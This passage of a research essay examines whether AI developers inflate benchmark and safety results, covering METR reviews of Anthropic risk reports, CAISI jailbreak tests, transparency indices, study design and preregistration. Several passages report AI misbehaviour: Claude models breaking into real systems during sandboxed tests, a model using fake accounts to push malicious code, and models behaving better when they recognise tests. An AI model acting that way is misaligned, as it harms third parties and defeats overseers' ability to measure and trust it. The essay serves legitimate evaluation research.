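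The results on invented facts show how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose model A refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 15 correctly and gets 15 wrong. Model B refuses 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. As a share of all questions, A's error rate is 15% and B's is 40%, so A looks much safer. As a share of the questions each model answered, A's error rate is 50% and B's is 44%, so B looks slightly better. Each developer could publish the measure that favors its own model without misreporting anything.

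We also can't tell from the exchange how far either company's published safety scores were inflated, because it mainly compared different models within each company's tests instead of producing matched pairs. OpenAI did write that Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's reasoning models matched what it had seen internally. In the same announcement, OpenAI described improvements in GPT-5, which it had released after the testing and Anthropic had not examined. As in the medical studies, the surrounding claims were more promotional than the results.

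### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. In September 2025, it reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

DeepSeek had published its own assessment in the journal *Nature* that month. It rated the built-in safety of the original R1 as moderate, comparable to an early version of GPT-4o, and wrote that a separate filter made the whole system safer.

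The two very different descriptions are not directly comparable, because they cover different versions of R1. A model may also refuse most harmful requests when they are made plainly but comply when a jailbreak is used. DeepSeek's filter is separate from the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without it. CAISI, like DeepSeek, has an interest in the results, since it is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American technology. The figures show that a buyer who read only DeepSeek's overall rating could badly misjudge how the model behaves under attack, but not that DeepSeek misreported a score.

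### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Unlike jailbreak tests, which produce a percentage, Anthropic's risk reports end in a verbal rating, such as "low", that rests on a long chain of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made eight main claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Among other things, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm undetected), that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm.

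*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

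The developer and the outsider gave the same rating for different reasons, so comparing only the ratings would show no gap. The reasons matter a great deal for the next model. If the current model is safe because it is well trained, a more capable one with the same training might be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, that reason will stop applying as abilities grow.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

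An earlier review followed the same pattern. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

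METR and Anthropic came closer to a real disagreement over the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have limited means of judging this. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

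Anthropic made some of the corrections itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters meant to catch bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, so the February verdict had been too favorable. No outside test of the public model would have revealed the gap, and Anthropic had apparently not known about it either.

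Preparing for outside scrutiny can also reveal problems that a developer has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, so this result depends partly on the developer's own model.

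### Why a safety gap is harder to measure

To measure a reporting gap, an outsider has to repeat the developer's test. If the test covers a dangerous subject, the developer may be unable to share the questions safely, and publishing a benchmark might spread the knowledge it tests for.

The outsider's result may also depend on the developer's. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the published summary. This approach is reasonable for getting a quick judgment from experts, but it measures inflation poorly because errors in the 212 scores would influence both Anthropic's result and METR's.

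Strong models are harder to evaluate because a hazard test can rule out a danger only if the model fails it. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the results could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had to rely partly on other evidence to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of automated research have also reached their ceiling. The assessment then depends more on surveys and expert judgment, which leave more room for an optimistic reading than a score does.

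Retesting a model on a mathematics benchmark can settle whether it solves 80% of the problems, but for some risks there is no agreed true value to compare a developer's claim with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

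Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misconduct rate of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 2.9%. Measured misconduct falls by about half, although both models misbehave 20% of the time in real use. This creates a field gap but no reporting gap, because an outsider who repeats the test will get the same result as the developer.

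Evaluators disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects current models' results. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute and Anthropic examined them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

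### Do safety results differ by source of income?

Most of this evidence covers too few developers to show whether business models predict inflated results. The METR reviews concern one company, and a developer that lets critics read its internal reports may well differ from one that does not. Anthropic's source of income is also changing. It sells mainly to enterprises, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October 2026 it had filed to list its shares. In a reply reproduced there, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company has accepted large commercial costs for safety, for example through strict filters on biology, but he acknowledges that critics could suggest ulterior motives for each decision. A cautious reputation can help sell a product, so even a costly safeguard doesn't show that income has no influence.

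Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) covered many more developers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of social-impact reporting. They examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of that subject, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly.

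On a score of how much a report discloses, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside work on each subject, so a paper that ignored privacy would not turn up in the privacy search, while a developer's report that ignored it scored zero. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe their methods. The score does not measure whether the results were accurate.

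The study reports averages by type of organisation: 0.77 for academia, 0.56 for both industry and non-profits, and 0.36 for government. It doesn't group companies by how they earn money, but readers can try this with its figures for individual developers.

| Main source of income | Developers and average scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Google 1.30, Meta 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Enterprise contracts | Cohere 1.00, Anthropic 0.51, AI21 Labs 0.29 | 0.60 |
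| Non-profit or volunteer | BigScience 0.86, EleutherAI 0.61, Ai2 0.60 | 0.69 |

The ranking could easily be chance, because each group has only two or three developers. The two advertising companies disclosed the most, which would fit the idea that an unflattering result harms them less, but they are also by far the largest of these developers. Meta's average is also raised considerably by a score of 2.75 for environmental costs. Within the enterprise group, Cohere's average is more than three times AI21 Labs'.

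Openness doesn't consistently go with higher or lower scores either. Mistral and Z.ai release many open-weight models but averaged 0.32 and 0.29, compared with OpenAI's 0.74. On environmental costs, several developers of open models scored much better than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Mistral scored zero.

The trend over time counts against a simple explanation based on source of income. Meta described its tests for bias and harm in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, even though it earned its money from advertising throughout.

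In interviews with ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers, one said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoided reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Customers also influenced the choice of tests. One interviewee said that business customers care a lot about offensive output because they worry about their reputations, and much less about unequal performance across groups. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

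These interviews are the most direct evidence here that money affects safety testing. But they only describe which tests companies run and publish, and ten anonymous interviews cannot show whether a company that sells to enterprises would choose differently from one funded by advertising or investment.

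## Sorting developers by business model

A direct test would group developers by how they earn money, then compare the groups on the gap between the scores developers report and the scores others get when testing the same models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) grouped 13 AI companies this way in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but they compared how much the companies disclose, not how accurate their test scores are.

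### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself (including its evaluations), and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

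The researchers sorted companies by whether they have a consumer app on the Google Play store and whether they sell access to their flagship model through their own API. Companies with both are classed as hybrid, those with only the API as enterprise-focused, and those with only the app as consumer-focused.

| Category | Companies and scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68.0 |
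| Hybrid | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30.3 |
| Consumer | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 |

(The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic and Meta. The table uses the ones that fit its overall average of 40.69.)

This rule is easy to check, but it classifies companies by how they deliver their models, not by where their money comes from. Google and Meta both get most of their revenue from advertising, yet they fall into different categories. Anthropic sells mainly to enterprises but counts as hybrid because it also has an app. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund owns and finances, is in the same category as OpenAI. The Index has no category for developers that rely on investors, and it leaves out non-profits. It therefore provides little evidence about most of the predictions for each business model.

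### Why enterprise companies scored higher

The enterprise companies averaged more than twice as much as the hybrids. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because only 3 of the 715 possible groups of four companies average 68 or more.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information. A company that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data, the risk tests and the available safeguards. A person choosing a chatbot has less use for these details.

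However, only seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the Index. These included all four enterprise companies but only three of the other nine (Google, Meta and OpenAI). For the remaining six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. A company that writes its own report can reveal things that no outsider could find, such as its organisation chart. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25.

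Comparing only the seven companies that wrote their own reports partly corrects for this. The enterprise average is still 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI average about 36. Most of the difference remains, at 32 points compared with 39 when all nine other companies are included. The evidence is weaker with so few companies, since two of the 35 possible groups of four from these seven (about 6%) would average at least 68.

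The choice of companies also favored the enterprise group. The researchers contacted 23 developers and scored some prominent hybrid and consumer companies even though they did not submit a report. They did not do this for any enterprise company, so all four in the Index had chosen to cooperate. The companies that declined included Cohere, which sells to businesses, and one that said this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused firms. If the researchers had scored two reluctant enterprise companies at 25, the average for the reports they wrote themselves, the enterprise average would have been 54 instead of 68.

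According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

Earlier editions give a stronger reason for doubt. Of the six companies in all three editions, the two that now count as enterprise-focused scored lowest in 2023, with 25 for AI21 Labs and 12 for Amazon. Meta scored highest, with 54. One would not expect this order to reverse within two years if selling to enterprises made companies open. The researchers wrote every report themselves in 2023 and began asking companies to write them in 2024. That year, AI21 Labs and Writer each earned about half of their points from information they had not previously published. The researchers also replaced most of the indicators in 2025, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

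Meta's disclosure score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95, although neither company had changed its main source of income. A company's management can evidently decide to disclose much more or much less without changing its business model.

### What the companies disclose about their tests

Most of the Index is unrelated to evaluations. The enterprise companies' lead is largest on inputs such as data and computing power, where they earned about five times as many points as the others. But three groups of indicators cover capability tests, risk tests, and mitigations (measures that make a model safer). The table averages the companies' published results on each group.

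| Indicators | Enterprise | Hybrid | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (4 indicators) | 63% | 32% | 25% |
| Risks (5 indicators) | 60% | 23% | 10% |
| Mitigations (5 indicators) | 60% | 34% | 0% |

The enterprise companies lead here too, but less consistently within each category. On risks, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60%, the same as AI21 Labs and more than Amazon or Writer, which each scored 40%.

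The most relevant indicators measure whether a company published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for an outsider to reproduce them. Four companies published risk results when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible. Three published tests of how well their mitigations work, and none of those were reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

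Only two of the 13 companies have reproducible capability tests, and both sell to enterprises. Two companies picked at random from the 13 would both be enterprise companies about 8% of the time. The two companies with reproducible tests also release their models' weights, so openness could explain the result equally well.

Full marks on these indicators would not show that a score is accurate. A developer that releases all its code would earn the reproducibility point even if it inflated its score by publishing only the best of ten runs. An accurate score from a single run would miss that point if the developer released no code.

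The Index awards points for publishing results, and its method does not include rerunning any tests. For the risk evaluation indicator, for instance, IBM listed scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven types of harm. The results that Wan and colleagues quote are labeled Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed Granite 3.3. IBM may also have listed results for the newer version, but the example shows how a company can earn a point for disclosure without readers learning how its current model performs.

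Transparency could still reduce inflation indirectly. A developer that publishes its code makes an inflated score easier to expose, so it has more reason to be careful. Testing whether transparent developers have smaller gaps would require data on the gaps themselves.

### Which benchmarks developers advertise

A developer can also mislead by choosing which tests to advertise. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their launch announcements during 2025, and found 231 across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases that mentioned any benchmark.

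Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A developer that writes the test, runs it and decides whether to publish the score has more ways to produce a flattering result, though it may have created the benchmark simply to measure something that older ones miss.

The study does not group developers by business model. Its closest comparison is between closed models, open-weight models and fully open-source ones, whose makers release more than the weights.

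| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 35 | 94 | 10 |
| Benchmarks that appeared in only one release of that type | 23.7% | 39.3% | 55.1% |
| Benchmarks that appeared in three or fewer | 51.3% | 66.5% | 87.7% |

Developers of closed models reused benchmarks more often. The high figures for open-source models may mean little, since ten releases offer few chances to use a benchmark twice. A small number of releases can't explain the difference between open-weight and closed models, because there were many more open-weight releases. Open-weight developers may choose more unusual tests, or they may release a wider variety of specialised models that need such tests. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

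The two groups also prefer different tests. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was the one used most often for open-weight models but ranked only 14th for closed ones. GPQA Diamond ranked first for closed models and fourth for open-weight ones. If researchers relied on the scores developers published, a difference between open and closed developers could therefore come from the choice of tests.

None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety, so launch announcements provide no safety scores for an outsider to check. Developers may still have run safety tests, since they usually report them in longer technical documents, which Baack and colleagues left out. The study also includes none of the four companies that the Index classifies as enterprise-focused.

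### Studies of AI papers by funder

Much of the evidence on funding in medicine comes from sorting published papers by who funded them. Researchers have begun to sort AI papers this way, but so far they have not measured whether the results are inflated.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the acknowledgements to identify any funders. The industry-funded share rose from less than 2% before 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to cite recent work. These findings don't show whether the papers' results favored the funder, since a paper could attract many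 citations because it is good, has a famous funder or exaggerates.

Papers can also be sorted by their authors' employers. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found at least one author with an industry affiliation on 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language processing. By 2024 the share was more than a third. Only 2.68% of all the papers came entirely from industry, so most papers with an industry author were collaborations with academics. Bosten and Kleinberg count any industry affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. They did not compare the papers' results.

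Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, came closest to measuring favorable reporting. They looked for spin, meaning language that makes a tool seem more beneficial than it is, in 423 studies of medical AI from 2023. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results. In 24%, the researchers recommended using the tool in clinical practice without having tested it on outside data in the same study. Yuan and Tan recorded each study's funding and competing interests, but their published summary doesn't compare industry-funded studies with the rest. Adding that comparison would be simple, and it would resemble the medical research on conclusions more closely than anything yet published about AI.

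Even so, it would separate industry from everyone else, as the drug studies do. To learn about business models, researchers would also have to distinguish between AI companies.

### Reporting gaps by business model

Anyone can take a first step by combining the Index's categories with the seven gaps that Epoch AI measured on GPQA Diamond.

| Developer | Index category | Weights | Index score | Reporting gap |
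|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Consumer | Open | 31 | +2.8 |
| Anthropic | Hybrid | Closed | 46 | +1.7 |
| Google | Hybrid | Closed | 41 | +1.6 |
| OpenAI | Hybrid | Closed | 35 | +1.2 |
| xAI | Hybrid | Closed | 14 | +0.5 |
| Alibaba | Hybrid | Open | 26 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek | Hybrid | Open | 32 | −0.2 |

Six of the seven developers are hybrid, one is consumer-focused and none is enterprise-focused. This sample therefore can't be used to test whether enterprise sellers have smaller gaps, which is the only prediction the Index could help to test. The comparison between Meta and the hybrids, which average +0.9, depends on a single Meta model whose gap could easily be due to chance.

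Sorting the models by openness gives a slightly larger difference. The three open-weight models have an average gap of 1.0 points, and the four closed models have an average gap of 1.25. The difference of 0.25 points has a standard error of about 2.1, based on Epoch AI's standard errors alone, so the data are compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction.

The more transparent companies had slightly larger gaps, with a correlation of about 0.4 between the Index score and the gap. With seven companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so this result is not evidence that transparency makes scores less accurate, nor does it support using a company's transparency to judge how accurate its scores are.

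A different choice of model could change these averages considerably. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the ten-point difference to test settings. Using this model instead of Claude Opus 4.1 to represent Anthropic would have raised the average gap for closed models from 1.25 points to 3.3. Anthropic developed both models, so its business model can hardly explain the difference between their gaps.

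Sorting the companies by source of income instead of by the Index's rule gives yet another result. Google and Meta, which rely on advertising, have an average gap of 2.2 points, while the other five average 0.7. This is the opposite of the prediction that advertising companies would have small gaps, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone could also easily find a pattern after seeing the data, because there are 63 ways to divide seven developers into two groups and some of them will always show a difference.

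### Designing the missing study

A proper study would need to settle how to classify developers before anyone looked at the gaps. Two researchers who had not seen the scores could record each developer's largest source of income in the year before each launch. They would need a rule for companies with no dominant source and another for private companies that publish no accounts. They could then repeat the analysis with the Index's simpler rule. The result would not be very convincing if it depended on which classification they used.

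The sample would have to include enterprise sellers whether or not they wanted to take part. IBM, Amazon, AI21 Labs and Writer would be a good start because they differ in other ways. IBM and Amazon are large, while AI21 Labs and Writer are small. IBM and AI21 Labs released the weights of the models in the Index, and Amazon and Writer did not. If selling to enterprises has an effect, it should show up in all four.

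Comparing developers requires scores on the same benchmarks, which is difficult because developers advertise different ones. The researchers could choose a few widely used benchmarks in advance and record which scores each developer left out. Replacing the missing scores with others the developer had published would reintroduce the selection problem.

They would also need to match the harness, the program that runs the evaluation. Epoch AI found that even for simple multiple-choice questions, these programs word the prompt differently and use different default temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and the default was 1.0 in OpenAI's program for its gpt-oss models and 0.5 in one from the chip company Groq.

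It would be best to test every model twice, once in the developer's harness and once in a standard one. Suppose a developer reports 80%, and an outsider gets 79% in the developer's harness and 72% in the standard one. Seven points of the eight-point gap come from the harness, and one comes from something else, such as a lucky run. A single retest in the standard harness would show only the total gap. If only two of 13 companies publish their code and prompts, the researchers would have to ask the others for them or guess.

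Some of the data already exist. Reuel and colleagues label each result in their database as first-party, third-party or collaborative, based on the evaluator's relationship to the developer. The study could pair first-party results with third-party ones and keep collaborative results separate, because a developer may have influenced those. It would also have to confirm that the two scores in a pair came from different organisations, because the database's formal test for whether a score has several sources counts records, and one organisation could have supplied two of them.

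SPAR's method flags any pair whose gap is more than three standard deviations from the average for that benchmark, to stop data-entry errors from distorting the results. But a very large gap may also be the clearest case of inflation. The 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was real and came from the harness. The researchers should check extreme pairs by hand and report the results with and without them.

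The analysis should account for each developer's size, country and openness, and for the age of its AI model, because any of these could affect the gaps regardless of business model. Country is the hardest to account for because both Chinese developers in the Index are hybrid, so the analysis can't compare different business models within China.

A safety version of the study is not yet practical, because only one of 13 companies has reproducible risk tests, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

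### How large a difference the study could detect

Even a careful study might miss a real effect because there are so few developers. A power calculation estimates how large a difference has to be before a study is likely to find it.

The calculation starts with how much gaps vary from pair to pair. For Donahue's 194 pairs, SPAR gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points for the average gap, a half-width of 1.52 points. Dividing this by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.776, and multiplying that by √194 gives a standard deviation of about 10.8 points.

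Suppose the study has 13 developers with 15 pairs each, for a total of 195. Gaps from the same developer are likely to resemble one another, since one team runs the tests in similar ways. Assume a correlation of 0.1 between them. This means that 10% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from lasting differences between developers, and the other 90% varies from pair to pair. Only the second part shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The variance of one developer's average gap is therefore

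10.8² × (0.1 + 0.9/15) = 18.7

and its standard deviation is √18.7, or about 4.3 points.

If four of the developers are enterprise sellers and nine are not, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is

4.3 × √(1/4 + 1/9) = 2.6 points.

The comparison has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With a standard error of 2.6 points, that is about 7.3 points. A more exact calculation, which allows for the small number of developers, gives about 8.

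This is a very large difference. If the gap averaged five points across all 13 developers and the enterprise sellers had no gap, the other nine would average 7.2. The study would therefore have a good chance of success only if enterprise sellers hardly inflated their scores and everyone else inflated theirs a lot.

Collecting more pairs would help only to a limited extent. With unlimited pairs, the 0.9/15 term would disappear but the 0.1 term would remain, so the smallest detectable difference would still be nearly six points. Lin and Lin's 824 pairs, spread evenly over the same 13 developers, would reduce it only to about 6.1.

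The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Correlation within a developer | Detectable difference, 15 pairs each | Detectable difference, unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | No lower limit |
| 0.05 | 6.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.1 | 7.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 0.2 | 9.1 points | 8.1 points |

Somebody could estimate the correlation from SPAR's existing data before starting a new study.

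Including more developers, particularly enterprise sellers, would make smaller differences detectable. With 13 in each group, the smallest detectable difference falls to 4.7 points. But detecting a difference of two points would take about 73 developers in each group, and there may not be that many with comparable published scores.

Controlling for other characteristics could make a difference between business models harder to detect. If size, country, openness and model age together explained half the variation in which developers are enterprise sellers, the standard error would grow by a factor of about 1.4. The smallest detectable difference would then rise from 7.3 points to about 10, unless the controls also explained some of the variation in the gaps.

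Less noisy measurements are the most promising way to detect a difference. The seven gaps on GPQA Diamond have a standard deviation of about one point, much less than the 4.3 assumed above for a developer's average. If all 13 developers' gaps varied that little, a single pair from each would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.7 points. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on seven gaps, and the smallest detectable difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.7 points. GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to rerun, which may be why developers have so little room to inflate their scores on it. A study limited to such tests could be precise and still miss inflation on agentic ones.

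### Following a company as its income changes

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by following the same developers over time and comparing each company's gaps before and after its main source of income changes. Any lasting trait of the company, such as a careful testing team, would affect both periods and cancel out. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar design for individual researchers, comparing their work before and after they join industry.

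This removes the part of the variance that limited the comparison between developers. With 15 pairs before the change and 15 after, the variance of one company's change in average gap is

2 × 10.8² × 0.9/15 = 14.0

which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A study of one company could therefore detect only a change of about 10.5 points. If four companies changed their business models in the same way and nine did not, it could detect a difference of about 6.3 points between the two groups. With 50 pairs in each period, this falls to about 3.4. Unlike in the comparison between developers, collecting more pairs keeps helping, provided that the companies' other habits stay the same.

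The nine unchanged companies are important because gaps may shrink everywhere as testers improve their harnesses. The researchers should also retest old and new models in the same harness before the developer withdraws the old ones.

Suitable changes are rare, however, and companies seldom change only one thing at once. Mistral's score in the Index, for example, fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025. The Index's researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and in the second year they also had to write the report, which Mistral had previously written itself. The Index does not show how much each change contributed to the fall. Income can also change gradually, as when a company funded by investors builds up enterprise sales. Researchers would then have to relate the size of the gap to the share of income from each source, which most private developers do not publish.

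## Preregistration and independent replication as remedies

Many of the obstacles to comparing developers exist because outsiders lack information. They don't know how often a developer ran a test, which results it left out, or what results they would have got themselves with the same harness. Medical researchers had similar problems with drug trials and adopted two remedies, preregistration and independent replication. Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, measures and analysis plan before anyone knows the results. In independent replication, people with no stake in the first result repeat the study or test.

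### How trial registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law required the registration of clinical trials and led to the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, according to *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*. The register opened in 2000. Medical journals then gave researchers a strong incentive to use it. *Surgical trials and trial registers* reports that an international committee of journal editors decided in 2004 to consider reports of trials only if the trials were registered. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting patients on or after 1 July 2005, and many other journals copied it.

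Congress strengthened the trial registration law in 2007, after scandals over a group of antidepressants. *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency* argues that the earlier requirements had failed because they lacked enforcement. Researchers running most US drug trials must now register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, as *Clinical trial registration and reporting* explains. They must state which outcomes they will measure, how and when, and report results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, the trial's main measure.

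Many researchers still did not post their results. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* examined 243 registered studies, not all of which were covered by the law, and found results on the register for only 73.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

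Only the later trials were registered before publication, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparators probably don't explain the drop. But the later treatments may have been less effective, or standard care may have improved enough to leave less room for a benefit.

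The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to report those benefits as their main results, about half of the later trials would have looked positive, close to the earlier rate.

However, funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them were probably under way before anyone could register them. If a trial had already started, registration cannot have fixed its primary outcome from the start.

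### Outcomes switched after registration

Registration also works only if researchers keep to what they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015, comparing each paper with the plan its researchers had filed or published before the trial began.

Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were unplanned. The researchers did not judge whether each change made the treatment look better, so the figures measure departures from the plans rather than bias.

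The researchers wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five published none. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. A register of AI test plans would need somebody to do similar work after every launch, and a place outside the developer's control to publish corrections.

### Detailed plans and registered reports

A registration can be too vague to constrain researchers. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in economics, where researchers can register little more than an outline. Researchers had registered 83 of these studies before the trial ended, and had filed a detailed analysis plan for 44 of the 83.

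Registration alone made no visible difference to publication bias. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely as a non-significant one to be published if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times if it wasn't. Among registered trials, the figure was 1.38 with a detailed analysis plan and 2.09 without one. Results close to the 5% significance threshold were also about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant with a plan.

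This evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, and more careful researchers may have been more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis, and they found no such difference at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan also did not do significantly better than unregistered trials. The medical evidence is mixed too. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship shrank after journals began to require preregistration, but Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study that found no change in medical journals' results near the significance thresholds.

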